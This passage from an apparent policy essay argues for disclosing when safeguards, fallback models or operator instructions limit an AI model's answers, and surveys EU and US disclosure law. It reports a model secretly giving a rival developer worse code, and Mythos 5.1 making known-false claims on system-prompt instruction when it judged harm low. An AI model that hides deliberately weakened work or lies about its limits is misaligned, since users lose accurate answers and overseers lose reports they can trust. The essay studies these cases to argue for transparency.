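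| More to chosen evaluators | Someone independent can check scope and error rates | Risk of leaks; the provider may choose friendly evaluators | Crash investigators needed flight recordings and fault rates |

The cockpit column gives reasons to expect each kind of disclosure to help. But nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiments in a chat window, so the column doesn't prove that any of them works there.

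Providers can say that a limit exists with little effort, and they rarely have a good reason not to. But if that is all they disclose, users will be like the readers of Fable 5's system card, who knew of a possible cause but couldn't connect it with any particular answer. The disclosure may even make matters worse for a while, because people who had never thought of the limit will start to suspect it everywhere.

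A notice is most useful when it appears on the affected answer. Users can miss one shown elsewhere, as some Claude Code users missed the dialog box about reduced effort. A label on the answer distracts the user less than a pop-up, and it is still there when somebody reads the transcript a month later.

A provider worried about probing could delay the notice. At the end of each week, it might tell an account holder that a safeguard had weakened 14 answers and link to them. Somebody testing thousands of variations would lose the instant feedback, while an honest researcher could still discard the affected results and complain. But by then the researcher may have acted on a bad answer. A week is too long to wait for a medical or security question, so an outright refusal would be safer.

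Providers should usually name the category that triggered a block. A biologist who sees "cyber" on a question about cell cultures knows at once that the classifier has made a mistake. For a few very dangerous subjects, a provider could reasonably use one broad label for several categories. The notice should also avoid implying that the user meant harm, because a block doesn't establish that.

An attacker who already knows that a block occurred learns little from the name of the model that answered. Disclosing the name can also matter for safety. In its tests of the whole system, Anthropic found that falling back from Fable 5.1 to a less well aligned model caused minor regressions on several measures of behaviour. An evaluator who didn't know which model had answered would attribute the second model's misbehaviour to Fable 5.1.

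Dated change notes are most useful when they include accidental changes as well as deliberate ones. OpenAI's notes on thinking times in early 2026 did this, so users could later tell the deliberate cut from the mistaken one. The notes don't have to give reasons. A note such as "We lowered the default length of answers on 16 April" would have been enough for many puzzled users of Claude Code.

When a provider can't safely give everyone some information, such as a classifier's error rate on particular kinds of request, it can give evaluators access instead. Anthropic already offers Mythos 5, which lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards, to a small group of partners. An evaluator with both versions could measure what those safeguards do. But most of the first partners were cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and access for defensive work doesn't imply permission to audit the provider. An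 auditor would also need the freedom to publish an unwelcome result.

A sensible minimum for an ordinary assistant would be a public list of the kinds of limit, a label on each affected answer naming the model that wrote it, and a dated record of changes. Anthropic now provides much of this for its safety classifiers. The researcher's unfinished table would still be unexplained, though, if a line in the operator's system prompt caused it.

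### The existence of an instruction and its text

Operators often have good reasons to keep the text of a system prompt private. It may contain business information or details that would help someone manipulate the assistant. But these reasons rarely justify hiding the fact that instructions exist, or that they limit what the assistant will do.

For the sixty reports, the assistant could say, "I've been set up to keep jobs short, so I can't finish this table here." If the operator doesn't want to disclose even that, the assistant could say that it can't complete the table and that the researcher should try another tool. With either version, the researcher learns that repeating the request is pointless without seeing any of the prompt's wording. If the assistant is stopping because of an instruction, "This seems a natural place to pause" gives a false reason.

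Both leading companies' rules for their models make roughly this distinction. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, whatever the operator's instructions, so that they can look for help elsewhere, but it doesn't have to say why. It may decline to reveal a system prompt but may not lie. The constitution also treats it as dishonest for Claude to deliberately give weaker work while pretending otherwise.

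Under the 2025 editions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, an assistant may keep confidential instructions private but must never lie about having them. In one worked example, a customer wants to cancel a subscription, and the assistant should not interpret the operator's instructions in a way that leaves the customer with no way to proceed.

These rules apply to what the model writes, but much of what limits an answer happens elsewhere, as with the silent safeguard. Claude would have broken its constitution if it had decided to give a rival developer worse code and hidden the fact. When Anthropic produced the same result with a steering vector, the model might have been honestly doing its best with the abilities it had left. A company should have a very good reason for secretly giving users worse answers if it forbids its model to do so.

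Models also don't always follow the rules. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When instructed in a system prompt to make claims it knew to be false, such as that the moon landing was faked, it complied more often if it judged the harm to be low. Anthropic's summary gives no result for an instruction to deny having a limit. A model might well judge that harmless too, so an operator who wants honest answers about limits should ask for them in the system prompt and test whether the model gives them.

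### What the law requires

Neither EU nor US law has a general rule that providers must tell users when a limit has affected a particular answer, though several laws come close.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers of general-purpose models must also give the businesses that build on them enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. This documentation could mention a safeguard, but it goes to the operator, and the Act doesn't require the operator to pass it on to the bank customer or the researcher. Users of high-risk systems are better protected, because those systems must come with instructions that describe their limitations.

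European consumer law may do more for someone with a paid subscription. Under the Digital Content Directive of 2019, a trader that changes a digital service beyond what is needed to keep it working as agreed must have a valid reason stated in the contract and tell the consumer clearly. If the change makes the service noticeably worse, the consumer must usually get advance notice and may be able to end the contract. These rules apply more clearly to a later cut in quality than to a limit present from the first day, like Fable 5's. They also protect consumers, but many people doing frontier AI work are business customers. A separate directive on unfair commercial practices forbids traders to leave out information that consumers need to decide on a purchase.

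The Digital Services Act has the closest European model for a notice on each answer. Social networks and other hosting services that remove a user's post or make it less visible must normally tell the user why. The rule covers content that users publish, so it wouldn't ordinarily apply to an assistant's weakened answer. Still, it shows that lawmakers have already considered hidden demotion and required individual explanations, even though these can help people evade the rules.

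In the United States, customers' main federal protection is the general ban on deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces. An omission can count as deception if it misleads reasonable customers about something that matters to them. The Commission has long held that fine print doesn't cure a misleading headline. A lawyer could argue that Anthropic's launch announcement misled customers by listing three visible safeguards and omitting the silent one. Anthropic could reply that it published the facts the same day and that the safeguard affected very few people. The outcome would depend on whether the omission influenced anyone's decision to buy.

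California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and the report must include any general restrictions on the model's use. A sentence in a system card could be enough to disclose those restrictions. The law doesn't require a label on the model's answers, so under this Act a developer could describe a silent safeguard once, at release, and never tell the people it affects.
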